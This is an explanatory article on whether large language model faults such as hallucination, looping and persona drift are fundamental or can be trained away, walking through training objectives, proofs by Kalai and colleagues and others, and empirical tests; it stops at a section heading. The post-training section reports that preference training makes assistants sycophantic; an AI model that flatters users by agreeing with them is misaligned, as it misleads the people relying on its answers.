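# Whether the deficiencies of large language models are fundamental or can be trained away

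## How language models are trained and what "fundamental" can mean

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that takes text as input and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek run on these models. They can write working software and pass professional exams, but they also state falsehoods, get stuck repeating themselves and give inconsistent accounts of who they are. Researchers disagree about whether these faults are inherent to the technology or whether better training can remove them, and part of the disagreement is over what "fundamental" means.

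A *hallucination* is a plausible statement that is false or that its claimed source does not support. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They asked DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which are wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

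*Looping* is when a model repeats the same text or reasoning steps without making progress. Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a looping model might write "So x must be 4. Let me check that again. So x must be 4. Let me check that again" until it hits a length limit.

Models can also misstate their identity. For example, a hypothetical assistant named Aria by its developer may tell a user that its name is ChatGPT. A related fault is *persona drift*, in which a model gradually departs during a conversation from the character that the developers or the user set.

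### Pretraining

Training starts with *pretraining*, in which the model learns to predict the next token of a very large body of text. The model as it stands at the end of this stage is the *base model*. Pretraining works by making one number as small as possible, the *cross-entropy loss*, which Kalai and colleagues write as

$$\mathcal{L}(\hat{p}) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\,[-\log \hat{p}(x)]$$

Here $x$ is a text drawn from the real distribution of texts $p$, $\hat{p}(x)$ is the probability the model gives to that text, and $\mathbb{E}$ takes the average over all such texts. An LLM arrives at the probability of a whole text by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, each conditioned on the tokens before it. Logarithms turn the product into a sum:

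$$-\log \hat{p}(x) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \hat{p}(w_i \mid w_1 \dots w_{i-1})$$

If each word in the sentence "Einstein was born in March" is one token, a model might give the five words the probabilities 0.01, 0.4, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.2. Their negative natural logarithms are 4.61, 0.92, 2.30, 0.69 and 1.61, which add up to 10.13, or about 2.0 per token. If more training raises the probability of "March" from 0.2 to 0.9, the last term drops from 1.61 to 0.11 and the average falls to about 1.7.

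This sum does not depend on whether the sentence is true. A training text that put Einstein's birth in June would push the model towards "June" by the same rule. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain summary of the research, points out that the training text has no true-or-false labels, only examples of fluent language.

The loss favours accurate probabilities. If seven in ten texts continue a phrase with one word and three in ten with another, the model gets its lowest loss by giving the words probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. A model is *calibrated* when the probabilities it assigns match how often it is right. Kalai and colleagues show that minimising cross-entropy tends to produce a form of calibration, and they prove that a calibrated base model must get some rare facts wrong.

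### Post-training

A base model continues text, so when given a question, it may continue with more questions, as in an exam paper, instead of an answer. *Post-training* is all the later training that turns the base model into an assistant, and developers usually combine several methods.

The simplest method is to collect example answers. People write good replies to a range of requests, and the model trains on them with the same cross-entropy loss as before. If the examples include some *abstentions*, replies such as "I don't know" in place of an answer, the model can learn to imitate those too.

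LLMs can be trained further on human preferences. Raters compare two replies to the same request and pick the better one, and a second network learns to predict their choices. Reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a high score, then shifts the LLM towards replies that the second network rates well. This makes assistants helpful, but because people like agreement, it also makes them sycophantic, meaning that they tend to agree with the user. *A practical risk framework for large language model use*, a guide for life scientists, treats sycophancy as a hazard for research.

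Where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming, developers can train a model without raters. Carlini (2025), in *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 from DeepSeek-V3. The developers gave V3 many hard problems and trained it to do more of what led to right answers and less of what led to wrong ones. In the simplest form of this training, the reward depends only on the final answer, so rambling reasoning that ends in the right answer gets the same reward as tidy reasoning.

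*Distillation* means training a student model on text written by a teacher model, which is usually stronger. It passes on skill with relatively little compute. The student also picks up the teacher's habits, and can pick up its mistakes or the name it uses for itself.

Any of these methods can be used for *targeted training*, in which the data or rewards are aimed at one fault. They can all also change what a model learned in pretraining. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show that the model was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. A proof about base models therefore does not apply to assistants without further argument.

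### Temperature

A trained model puts out probabilities, and a separate step has to turn them into text. The software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. This is *autoregressive generation*. How randomly the software picks depends on a setting, the *temperature* $T$, which changes each probability $p_i$ to

$$p_i(T) = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

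Suppose that only three months are in the running for the next token, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

| Temperature | March | April | May |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (greedy decoding) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.658 | 0.237 | 0.105 |
| 1 (unchanged) | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.415 | 0.322 | 0.263 |

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) describes the trade-off as one between accurate but repetitive text at low temperature and more varied text with more errors at high temperature. That holds as a rule of thumb, but a low temperature cannot supply a fact the model lacks. If the model spreads probability thinly over 365 possible birthdays, greedy decoding returns the same wrong date every time, while a higher temperature would return a different wrong date on each attempt.

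Because replies are drawn at random, a single reply is also weak evidence of how a model usually behaves. A screenshot of a blunder shows that the blunder can happen, but it takes many draws to find out how often. *A cross-sectional evaluation of Large Language Model answers to dental questions* put each question to six models five times at a temperature of 0.7, partly to improve the chances of catching at least one harmful answer.

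### Four senses of "fundamental"

Writers who call a fault fundamental may be making any of four claims, and evidence that settles one can be useless for settling another.

In the most sweeping sense, a fundamental fault is a *limit of computation*, one that no computable system can wholly avoid. Mohsin and colleagues claim this for hallucination, whatever the architecture or training method. Only a proof can establish such a limit. To contest it, a critic has to find a gap in the proof or show that it defines the fault differently from the way users do. Test scores can't settle the question, because a model that erred once in a billion replies would still fit the theorem. The limit can therefore be real but matter little in practice. Carlini similarly remarks that an ordinary computer has finite memory, unlike the ideal machine of computing theory, and that nobody minds in practice.

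A *limit of the objective* is a fault that any model, whatever its size, must have if it does well at the pretraining task. To support the claim that a fault is such a limit, researchers would need to derive it from the loss and show that base models, both small and large, all have it. A single base model with a very low loss and without the fault would be strong evidence against the claim. Its absence from a finished assistant would not be, because post-training replaces the pretraining objective with another.

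A *limit of the architecture* is a fault that follows from the network design or from autoregressive generation. Kalai and colleagues give the example of the trigram model, a design common in the 1980s and 1990s that predicts each word from the two before it. If the model has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" and the same sentence with "He", it uses only the words "out of" in both cases. It therefore cannot distinguish the sentence that needs "her mind" from the one that needs "his mind", and over the two sentences it must be wrong at least half the time. More data would not help, but a design that takes in the whole sentence removes the problem. A fault can be recognized as a limit of the architecture if it survives every change of training and goes away when the design changes.

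If further training removes a fault without changing a model's architecture, that is evidence that the architecture doesn't make the fault unavoidable. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. R1, which is V3 with further training, spelled the word out letter by letter and reliably reached the right answer, 1. The network receives the word in chunks such as "EEP", which makes counting letters awkward, but training was able to overcome this difficulty.

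The last of the four kinds is the *practical limit*, a fault that is not inevitable but persists under present data, incentives and costs. The typical evidence is that developers can reduce the fault when they try but have some reason not to try harder, such as a popular benchmark that gives no credit for "I don't know". The limit is gone once the fault disappears from ordinary products, and a proof that the fault was unavoidable would show that it belonged to one of the other three kinds. Practical limits may matter most to users, even though they sound like the mildest of the four, because users still face a fault that developers could remove but don't.

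People who accept the same findings from the paper by Kalai and his co-authors still disagree about whether hallucinations are inevitable. Illinois Tech's *Hallucinations are inherent to AI*, a university library's guide, cites the paper and tells students that hallucinations are inevitable, even if they become rarer. The Decoder makes the same claim in its headline, *OpenAI says ChatGPT will always make things up*. But OpenAI's own summary of the paper lists "Hallucinations are inevitable" as a misconception, on the grounds that a model can abstain when uncertain. Yet the same summary calls hallucinations "a fundamental challenge for all large language models".

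These writers can all accept that base models invent birthdays, that a model can decline to answer, and that the assistants now on sale still get things wrong. The librarian's word "inevitable" is correct for base models, where the limit comes from the training objective. OpenAI's denial is about what later training could achieve, and its phrase "fundamental challenge" is consistent with a practical limit. The Decoder's headline is harder to defend, because it attributes to OpenAI a view of finished assistants that OpenAI rejects in print.

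### The main positions

Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks LLMs are the wrong design for human-level intelligence. "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs," he said in a 2025 podcast quoted by Fortune (2025). *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (Brown University, 2026) reports the reasons he gave in a talk that April. He argued that a system that acts should be able to predict the next state of the world from the present state and the action the system might take. LeCun calls such a predictor a world model, and he said that almost no current AI agents can predict the results of their actions.

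Annelies Gamble, in *AI for the Real World*, quotes LeCun as calling having a model write out its working a "very, very inefficient way" of pushing autoregressive systems towards reasoning. He does grant, according to French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026), that LLMs can pass the bar exam and write code.

LeCun's argument is about whether the architecture of LLMs can reach human-level intelligence. An LLM could stop inventing birthdays and still have no world model in LeCun's sense. His formula for how errors build up over a long output is more relevant to such faults. His company, AMI Labs, has raised over $1 billion to build an alternative to LLMs.

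Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, has argued for more than twenty years that neural networks are not enough by themselves. In February 2025 he declared in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* (Marcus, 2025) that pure scaling had failed to produce artificial general intelligence. By November 2026 his complaint had changed somewhat. In an interview reported in Infobae's *"La gran mentira" de la IA* (2026), he said that since late 2023 AI firms have surrounded their models with conventional programming, as he had long recommended, and do not want to admit it.

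The column adds a case that seems to support Marcus. Anthropic accidentally published the code of its programming assistant Claude Code, which ran to more than 500,000 lines. Researchers in Abu Dhabi and London estimated that 98.4% of it was infrastructure around a simple loop that calls the model. Lines of code are a poor measure of how much each part contributes to the results, though. Marcus's position also makes it unclear how to count a fault when an outside program catches a false statement before the user sees it. A customer would probably consider the model repaired, but Marcus could say that the network is as unreliable as ever and that the repair proves his point.

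Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher, doubts that anyone has shown where the limits are. He wrote in March 2025 that the laws of physics rule out building a tower to the moon, but that no comparable law exists for LLMs. Critics instead name things they expect the models never to do. Carlini had made such predictions himself. Around 2021 he was fairly sure that next-token prediction would not produce coherent text beyond a few paragraphs, and he was wrong. He discusses several other proposed limits, including the argument that a network performs only a fixed amount of computation per token and so cannot solve problems that take many steps. The computation per token is indeed fixed, but a model that writes out its working uses hundreds or thousands of tokens on one problem. He advises sceptics to name in advance the result that would change their minds, and to distinguish "can not"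 from "currently do not".

This argument is about the burden of proof, and Carlini acknowledges that it does not show that limits are absent. He still expects something fundamental to stop exponential growth in capability, admits that he has "no earthly idea" what it will be, and thinks that a plateau and a very rapid advance are both possible. He is not very concerned about invented facts when a user can check the output, for instance by running the code. He worries more about a model that errs so rarely that companies trust it with important decisions. He disclosed that he was to join Anthropic the following week, which is a possible conflict of interest, as is LeCun's company.

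Kalai and his co-authors, from OpenAI and the Georgia Institute of Technology, take a position between these camps. They agree with the critics that the trouble starts in pretraining, and their argument does not depend on next-word prediction or on the Transformer, the network design behind nearly all current LLMs. But in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version published in *Nature*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) deny that hallucination is "an inherent LLM deficiency" and attribute its persistence to tests that reward guessing. In a talk, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Santosh Vempala (2025), the Georgia Tech member of the group, proposed that tests instead give one point for a correct answer, zero for admitted uncertainty and a negative score for an error.

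Kalai and colleagues show that a system free of hallucinations can exist by describing a program with a calculator and a fixed list of questions and answers, which replies "I don't know" to everything else. This example refutes the unqualified claim that hallucinations are inevitable, provided that "I don't know" does not count as an error. It is much weaker evidence that an assistant could avoid hallucinations while being useful on any subject.

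## Why pretraining leads a model to state falsehoods

Kalai and colleagues derive their result about base models by comparing the task of writing valid statements with that of recognising them. A program that writes only valid statements has in effect sorted the valid ones from the rest. If nothing in the training data separates a person's real birthday from the other 364 dates, the sorting fails, so the writing must fail too. This is hard to prove because some models never err, such as one that answers "I don't know" to everything or one that recites documents from an error-free training set.

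The proof builds on earlier work by two of its four authors. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024; first circulated in 2023) showed that a calibrated model invents facts of a certain kind at a predictable rate. The 2025 proof also covers prompts, abstentions and other kinds of error.

### The Is-It-Valid problem

In the Is-It-Valid problem, every plausible string a model could produce belongs to either a valid set $\mathcal{V}$ or an error set $\mathcal{E}$. By assumption, the training text contains only valid strings. A classifier sees one string at a time and has to decide whether it is valid. Half the time the string comes from the training distribution $p$, and half the time it is drawn uniformly at random from $\mathcal{E}$.

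Nobody trains a base model for this task, but its probabilities are enough to attempt it. Kalai and colleagues accept a string as valid if the model gives it a probability $\hat{p}(x)$ above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, where $|\mathcal{E}|$ is the number of erroneous strings, and reject it otherwise. They then prove that

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta$$

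Here $\text{err}$ is the share of the model's own output that is erroneous, and $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is how often the classifier is wrong. The ratio $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$ is small wherever there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, $\delta$, measures miscalibration. If $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of strings above the threshold, then

$$\delta = |\hat{p}(\mathcal{A}) - p(\mathcal{A})|$$

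which is the gap between the share of the model's output that lies above the threshold and the share of real text that does.

Suppose, for example, that there are 1,000 people, every document is one sentence giving one person's birthday, and each person is equally likely to come up. There are 1,000 true sentences and 364,000 false ones, so the threshold is 1/364,000. The training data cover 800 of the people. A well-trained model gives each of those 800 birthdays the correct probability of 1/1,000. That leaves a probability of 0.2 for the other 200 people. The model has no information about their birthdays, so it spreads the 0.2 evenly over their 73,000 possible sentences, at 1/365,000 each.

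This is just under the threshold, so the classifier rejects all 73,000 sentences, which is wrong only for the 200 true ones. Those 200 make up a fifth of real text, and half of the test strings are real text, so they make up a tenth of the test. The bound is therefore 2 × 0.1 − 0.003 − 0, or 0.197. The model's actual error rate is 0.2 × 364/365, or 0.199.

The general proof deals separately with false strings that the classifier accepts and true strings that it rejects. An accepted false string has a probability of $1/(2|\mathcal{E}|)$ in the test but more than $1/|\mathcal{E}|$ under the model, so it adds at least twice as much to the model's error rate as to the classifier's. True strings are rejected when the model gives them a probability of $1/|\mathcal{E}|$ or less. If 0.2 of real text falls below this threshold, then so does 0.2 of the model's output, to within $\delta$. True strings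 can make up very little of that output, because there are at most $|\mathcal{V}|$ of them and each gets no more than $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, so the rest of it must be false.

The argument is the same for prompts, except that each question has its own valid and erroneous responses, and "I don't know" counts as valid. The ratio becomes the largest number of valid responses to any question divided by the smallest number of erroneous responses to any question. For true-or-false questions, this ratio is at least one, so the bound is useless. Kalai and colleagues therefore prove another bound for multiple-choice questions with one right option and no option to abstain. With $C$ options, the error rate is at least $2(1 - 1/C)$ times the lowest misclassification rate that any model of the same family could reach, and this bound has no $\delta$ term.

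The inequality covers every kind of error, so it also helps explain why base models make some mistakes and not others. They rarely misspell words, since spelling follows patterns that a classifier can learn. Like classifiers, they do badly on problems that are too hard to compute, such as decrypting a message without the key, and on questions unlike anything in the training text, such as whether a pound of feathers weighs less than a pound of lead. Birthdays are the extreme case because they have no pattern to learn.

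### Why training keeps δ small

The bound does not force a model to make errors if $\delta$ is large. In the toy world, a model that recites only the 800 known birthdays makes no errors. All of its output lies above the threshold, compared with 0.8 of real text, so $\delta$ is 0.2 and the bound drops below zero. But this model assigns zero probability to every true sentence about the other 200 people. Real text contains such sentences, so the model's cross-entropy loss is infinite.

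Kalai and colleagues use a rescaling argument to show that training also discourages milder versions of this. Take any model, multiply the probabilities of all strings above the threshold by a factor $s$, and then adjust everything so that the probabilities again add up to one. Written out, the new loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\hat{p}_s) = \mathcal{L}(\hat{p}) - p(\mathcal{A})\log s + \log\big(s\,\hat{p}(\mathcal{A}) + 1 - \hat{p}(\mathcal{A})\big)$$

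At $s = 1$, which leaves the model unchanged, the slope of this expression is $\hat{p}(\mathcal{A}) - p(\mathcal{A})$, and its magnitude is $\delta$. So if $\delta$ is not zero, a small change in $s$ lowers the loss, and the model was not at a minimum. Suppose a model puts 0.9 of its output above the threshold while only 0.8 of real text lies there. Setting $s$ to about 0.44 reduces the model's share to 0.8 and lowers the average loss by 0.044 per text.

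The argument requires a model flexible enough to imitate the rescaling, which is a modest requirement for a network with billions of parameters. A small $\delta$ is also easy to achieve, because $\delta$ compares the model with real text at a single threshold. A model that gave every string the same probability would have a $\delta$ of zero despite having learned nothing about the language.

Anyone with access to a model's probabilities can estimate $\delta$ by comparing a sample of training text with a sample of generated text. The evidence cited for large models is less direct, because the GPT-4 measurements come from a multiple-choice test, which Kalai and Vempala acknowledge is different from measuring the calibration of freely generated text. The case for a small $\delta$ in large base models therefore depends more on the mathematics of the loss than on measurement.

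### Facts that appear once

Kalai and Vempala illustrate the problem with a sentence about a woman who had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. A phone keyboard can usefully suggest "sandwich" after "tuna", but a program that uses the same probabilities to write whole sentences will report lunches that nobody ate. They call facts such as what someone ate for lunch arbitrary, because no rule determines them. A rule does determine whether 572 is less than 120,523, and Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason for a model to get that wrong.

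In the 2025 version, each question has one correct answer, picked uniformly at random from a set of possible answers and independently of every other question. The training text sometimes answers a question and sometimes has "I don't know". A *singleton* is a question that the training data answer exactly once, and the singleton rate $\text{sr}$ is the number of singletons divided by the number of training examples $N$. Kalai and colleagues prove that, whatever the learning algorithm, with a probability of at least 99%

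$$\text{err} \;\ge\; \text{sr} - \delta - \frac{2}{m} - \frac{6\ln N + 35}{\sqrt{N}}$$

where $m$ is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. They also describe an efficient algorithm that produces a calibrated model with, again with a probability of at least 99%,

$$\text{err} \;\le\; \text{sr} - \frac{\text{sr}}{M + 1} + \frac{13}{\sqrt{N}}$$

where $M$ is the largest number of wrong answers that any question has.

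Facts seen once matter to the error rate because their share of the training sample estimates how often a new example will contain a fact the model never saw. Alan Turing devised this estimate, and I. J. Good published it in 1953. In the supplement to the *Nature* version, Kalai and colleagues define the *missing mass* as the probability that a new example would not be in the training sample. Nobody can observe this directly, but one can remove an example from the sample and check whether it occurs among the rest. It will be absent exactly when it was a singleton, so the share of singletons estimates the missing mass. With 100 million examples, the guarantee that the paper quotes puts this estimate within about 0.0006 of the true value, with 99% probability.

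The last step is to show that the model errs on the missing mass. If the training data never give a person's birthday, the finished model cannot depend on it, so we can treat the birthday as if it were chosen after training. However the Is-It-Valid classifier labels the 365 dates, it will then be wrong half the time on average. Its misclassification rate is therefore at least about half the missing mass, and the factor of 2 in the main bound raises this to about the full missing mass.

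Suppose that a fifth of the training examples are singletons, that each person has 364 wrong dates, that there are 100 million examples and that $\delta$ is zero. The lower bound is

$$0.20 - \frac{2}{364} - \frac{6\ln 10^8 + 35}{10^4} = 0.20 - 0.0055 - 0.0146 \approx 0.18$$

and the upper bound is

$$0.20 - \frac{0.20}{365} + \frac{13}{10^4} = 0.20 - 0.0005 + 0.0013 \approx 0.20$$

The gap between the two depends heavily on the amount of data.

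| Training examples | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | none (below zero) | 0.33 |
| 1 million | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| 100 million | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| 10 billion | 0.19 | 0.20 |

The calibrated model behind the upper bound memorises every birthday it has seen, including those it has seen only once, and guesses only about the rest. The result therefore does not imply that models get the singletons themselves wrong.

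### What the proof uses

The proof does not depend on next-token prediction. A model that learned to predict whole documents at once would have the same loss and the same bound. Kalai and Vempala acknowledge that writing one token at a time may cause extra errors, because a transformer can begin a sentence that has no true ending, but they attribute this to limited computation, not the training objective. The network design does not matter either, since the proof represents the model only as a list of probabilities. Changing the architecture would not remove the bound unless it also changed what the model learned to predict.

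The training data in this setting contain no falsehoods, so cleaning up the data would not be enough to stop a model from stating them. Adding abstentions would not be enough either. In the theorem, a calibrated model learns to say "I don't know" about as often as the phrase appears in the training text. But the people who wrote that text abstained when *they* did not know a fact, regardless of whether the model had learned it. As a result, the model roughly matches the text's rate of abstention but abstains on the wrong questions, and it guesses at the rest.

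The proof assumes that training examples are independent draws from one distribution, that users' questions come from the same distribution, and that there is only one way to state each fact. Kalai and colleagues argue that relaxing such assumptions would generally make the model do worse. This is plausible if the training data contains falsehoods or users ask unfamiliar questions, but less so if answers are not uniformly random, as the proof also assumes. Real facts are often partly predictable. An Icelandic surname, for example, is a good clue to a birthplace, and a model that uses it will guess right more often than the theorem allows. Kalai and Vempala's bound still holds if some unseen facts are more likely than others, but it weakens in proportion to how far the probability of the most likely fact exceeds the average.

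Kalai and Vempala argue that some facts appear only once even in a corpus that covers most of the web, because developers remove duplicates and many web posts, such as meeting notes, contain details that nobody repeats. They add that in many kinds of data, the share of items that appear once stays roughly constant as the dataset grows. If this holds for facts, collecting more text will not bring the singleton rate to zero. Their argument is reasonable, but neither paper reports a singleton rate for a real training corpus, and the 20% figure for birthdays is an illustration.

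The same reasoning does not explain why models invent academic references, which are among the best-known hallucinations. References usually appear in several places, since authors list them on their CVs and indexes copy them, so Kalai and Vempala conclude that calibration does not statistically require a model to invent them. But when Kalai and colleagues asked ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama for the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation, each made up a different title and gave a wrong date (2002, 2005 and 2007 instead of 2001). One possible cause is that a network has too little capacity to store every title along with everything else. In that case, the fault would not be a limit of the training objective, and a model could look titles up in a database, even one built only from its own training data.

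### Why the result stops at base models

The main bound also implies that if a model makes no errors on facts it could not have learned, then $\delta$ must be large. Kalai and colleagues conclude that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, because only pretraining pushes $\delta$ towards zero. Their program with a calculator and a fixed list of answers shows how a model can avoid hallucinating. Suppose it stores 800 of the toy world's birthdays and replies "I don't know" about the other 200 people, in a world where real text always gives the date. Everything it writes is valid, and its $\delta$ is 0.2. It would be useless for predicting text, but that is not its purpose.

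In the *Nature* version, Kalai and colleagues write that aligned models should not hallucinate and should therefore be poorly calibrated. Poor calibration here means only that the model gives a date less often than the training text would. Such a model can still be accurate about how sure it is of its answers.

Abstention is central to avoiding hallucination because no amount of knowledge would let a model answer every question. In OpenAI's summary of the work, Kalai and colleagues reject the idea that rising accuracy will eventually end hallucination, since some questions are impossible to answer, whatever the size of the model.

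On this account, a model must give up calibration to avoid hallucinating, but that alone is not enough. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, asked whether a model could avoid hallucinating just by being uncalibrated. They use the earlier Kalai and Vempala framework and define *innovation* as the probability that a model gives to statements absent from its training data. A calibrated model must innovate when the missing mass is large enough, and they prove that a model that innovates will, with high probability, hallucinate. A model that never innovates cannot hallucinate, because the framework assumes that everything in the training data is true.

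In the toy world, a new sentence about one of the 200 unknown people is true only one time in 365. A model that cuts its guesses about them from 0.2 of its output to 0.1 is therefore no longer calibrated, but nearly all of the remaining guesses are still false. Under the weaker of two sets of assumptions, the original bound no longer guaranteed any hallucination once the corpus was large enough, so enough data might have eliminated it. Das and Srivastava's bound does not weaken as the corpus grows, although a larger corpus could still make a model less likely to produce new sentences.

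This result is narrower than the claim that any model that produces something new will produce falsehoods. The framework treats all unseen statements as equally likely to be true, and Das and Srivastava point out that it does not include a semantic notion of truth. A correct sum that appears nowhere in the training data is new and true, and a model that has learned arithmetic can tell it from an incorrect one. The result applies to facts such as birthdays and lunches. Even there, a model can avoid falsehoods as the database program does, by answering "I don't know", which is not a new claim about anybody.

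### Tests of the theory

Miao and Kearns (2025) ran the most direct test in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*. They began with bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it. They trained the models on lists from the film database IMDb, each giving an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. By changing how often facts were repeated, they varied the singleton rate (which they call the monofact rate) from 0 to 100%. Each model trained on 10,000 lists and then generated 10,000 of its own. The share of generated lists that were false rose roughly in a straight line with the singleton rate, from about 0% to about 50%.

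The theory predicts this direction, but the result is not a strict test of the inequality. A hallucination rate of 50% at a singleton rate of 100% is compatible with the bound only if miscalibration makes up the difference. Miscalibration did rise with the singleton rate, but Miao and Kearns say they treated the bound as a guide and did not check it strictly. Bigram models also have their own source of error, since they predict each item from only the previous one and can splice two real films into one that does not exist. The models with high singleton rates also had more facts to mix up, because a sample of 10,000 lists contains 10,000 different facts when every fact is a singleton, but at most 5,000 when none is.

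They then fine-tuned four small transformers, two versions of T5 and two of GPT-2, on invented biographies with seven details each. Again, data with fewer singletons led to less hallucination. In another experiment, they kept the singleton rate at 27.65% and deliberately worsened calibration by repeating 5% of the biographies ten times late in the training of the smallest T5 model. Miscalibration rose and hallucination fell by roughly 40%. The model's accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same, whereas it would have kept improving slowly without the intervention.

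The two GPT-2 models, however, hallucinated more when examples were repeated late in training, and only 8–10% less when they were repeated at the start. Repeating examples at both stages did not help any of the four models. These results do not contradict the theory, which gives only a lower bound on the error rate. Raising $\delta$ lowers that bound but does not necessarily lower the error rate itself. Because current chat models are closer in design to GPT-2 than to T5, the headline figure of 40% should not be assumed to apply to them. Miao and Kearns also warn that a model may start inserting the repeated facts where they do not belong.

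Kalai and Vempala reviewed the paper for the journal that published it in February 2026, so it probably doesn't misread their theory. But no outsiders have checked the experiments. The larger shortcoming is scale, since the researchers fine-tuned small, already pretrained networks on facts they had invented. A convincing test would count the singletons in a large base model's training corpus, compare the count with the model's errors, and repeat this for models of several sizes.

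Models can also hallucinate when they have the relevant facts. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,925 descriptions that each fitted two similar scientists, except for one detail that ruled one of them out. They gave finished assistants each description and the two names, and asked which scientist was meant, with web search turned off. They separately tested whether each model had the deciding facts about both people.

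Claude Sonnet 4.6, set to think only briefly, chose the wrong scientist in 23.90% of cases, and in 60.66% of those errors it had answered both factual questions correctly. Across all the models and settings, at most 5.50% of errors occurred when the model had got both facts wrong. When the prompt included the two scientists' profiles, the error rate was zero in six of the eight settings and at most 3.38% in the other two.

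Hu and colleagues attribute this to a shortcut in which associations that were frequent in pretraining outweigh the detail that should decide the answer. For example, when a user asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away, many models recommend walking, presumably because short distances and walking often appear together in text, even though the car has to get there too. The experiments show that models make these errors more clearly than they show why. In the mathematical version of the explanation, Hu and colleagues assume that the prompt does not shift the balance between the two candidates, which comes close to assuming the conclusion. They had no access to the training data, so they could not count the associations. The results also do not fit a simple preference for famous names, since models erred less often when the wrong scientist was the more famous one.

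The study explicitly excludes falsehoods that a model invents because it lacks knowledge, so it neither supports nor undermines the singleton bound. It does establish that the bound covers only part of what users call hallucination. Longer reasoning reduced the errors it documents in some models. Claude's error rate fell from 23.90% to 6.22% and DeepSeek's from 37.23% to 10.56%, while GPT-5.2 barely improved and Gemini got slightly worse. Teaching a model to abstain from answering questions about people missing from its training data would not prevent most of these mistakes, because the model had the facts and failed to use them.

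## Proofs that no model can avoid every error

The statistical bound of Kalai and colleagues holds only for base models, and a program can avoid it by abstaining. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) go further in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, arguing that every LLM must hallucinate, whatever its architecture, training data or prompts, because no computer program can be right about everything.

### The diagonal argument

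Xu and colleagues treat an LLM as a *computable function*, meaning a program that takes any string and returns another after finitely many steps. They assume a *ground truth function* $f$, which gives exactly one correct output $f(s)$ for each input $s$, rather than trying to define truth in the real world. A model hallucinates if, however many training examples it has seen, its output differs from $f(s)$ on at least one input.

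Their proof uses diagonalisation, a method Georg Cantor invented to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. The proof starts with a list of all possible inputs and a list of models, with each stage of a model's training as a separate entry. It then constructs a truth function that disagrees with the first model on the first input, with the second model on the second input, and so on. For example, if all the answers are numbers, the correct answer to input $k$ could always be one more than model $k$'s answer.

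| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **4** | 10 | 6 |
| Model 2 | 5 | **9** | 6 |
| Model 3 | 5 | 10 | **5** |
| Truth | 5 | 10 | 6 |

Each model in the table is wrong exactly once, which would hardly matter among infinitely many questions. Xu and colleagues therefore make the correct answer to question $k$ differ from the answers that the first $k$ models give to it. Setting it to one more than the largest of those answers changes the bottom row to 5, 11 and 7. Model $k$ is then wrong on question $k$ and every later question, so every model makes infinitely many errors.

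Mohsin and colleagues reuse both theorems, but their proof of the second, as first posted in November 2025, contains an error. They use the formula $k \bmod (k+1)$ to choose which model to contradict on input $k$. This always equals $k$, so the construction again contradicts each model only once. The theorem is still sound, because contradicting the models in the order 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 2 and so on would return to each of them infinitely often.

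The argument needs a list that a program can produce, and no program can list all the computable functions. If one could, the truth function built from the list would be computable and so would have to be on the list, but it contradicts every function there. Xu and colleagues therefore apply the argument to smaller sets, such as all programs whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. They place all current LLMs in this set. For computable models in general, they construct a separate truth function for each model, which that model gets wrong on some inputs.

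### The halting problem

The halting problem is a more natural example of a problem that models must sometimes get wrong. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can correctly decide, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop or run forever. Mohsin and colleagues infer that any LLM that answers such questions with yes or no must be wrong about infinitely many of them. Suppose it were wrong about only 50. Someone could write a short program that stores the correct answers to those 50 and passes every other question to the LLM. This program would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

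Mohsin and colleagues consider this relevant in practice because users ask LLMs whether a loop in their code will end. But the theorem doesn't show that any particular loop is difficult to judge, and the model in the proof can only answer yes or no. They describe refusing to answer as the alternative to hallucinating, although they count it as a sign of incompleteness. A model that answered only when it could prove its answer would never make a false claim about halting. Some tools for checking code already work this way.

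They also give a counting argument that applies to ordinary facts. There are $2^{10{,}000}$ possible answer keys for 10,000 unrelated yes-or-no questions, but only about $2^{1{,}001}$ models with descriptions of 1,000 bits or fewer. So for almost every answer key, no such model gets all the answers right. Real LLMs are far larger but still finite, so they can't store an unlimited number of unrelated facts. This limits the facts a model can supply without looking them up, but it doesn't force the model to invent the ones it lacks.

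### What counts as an error
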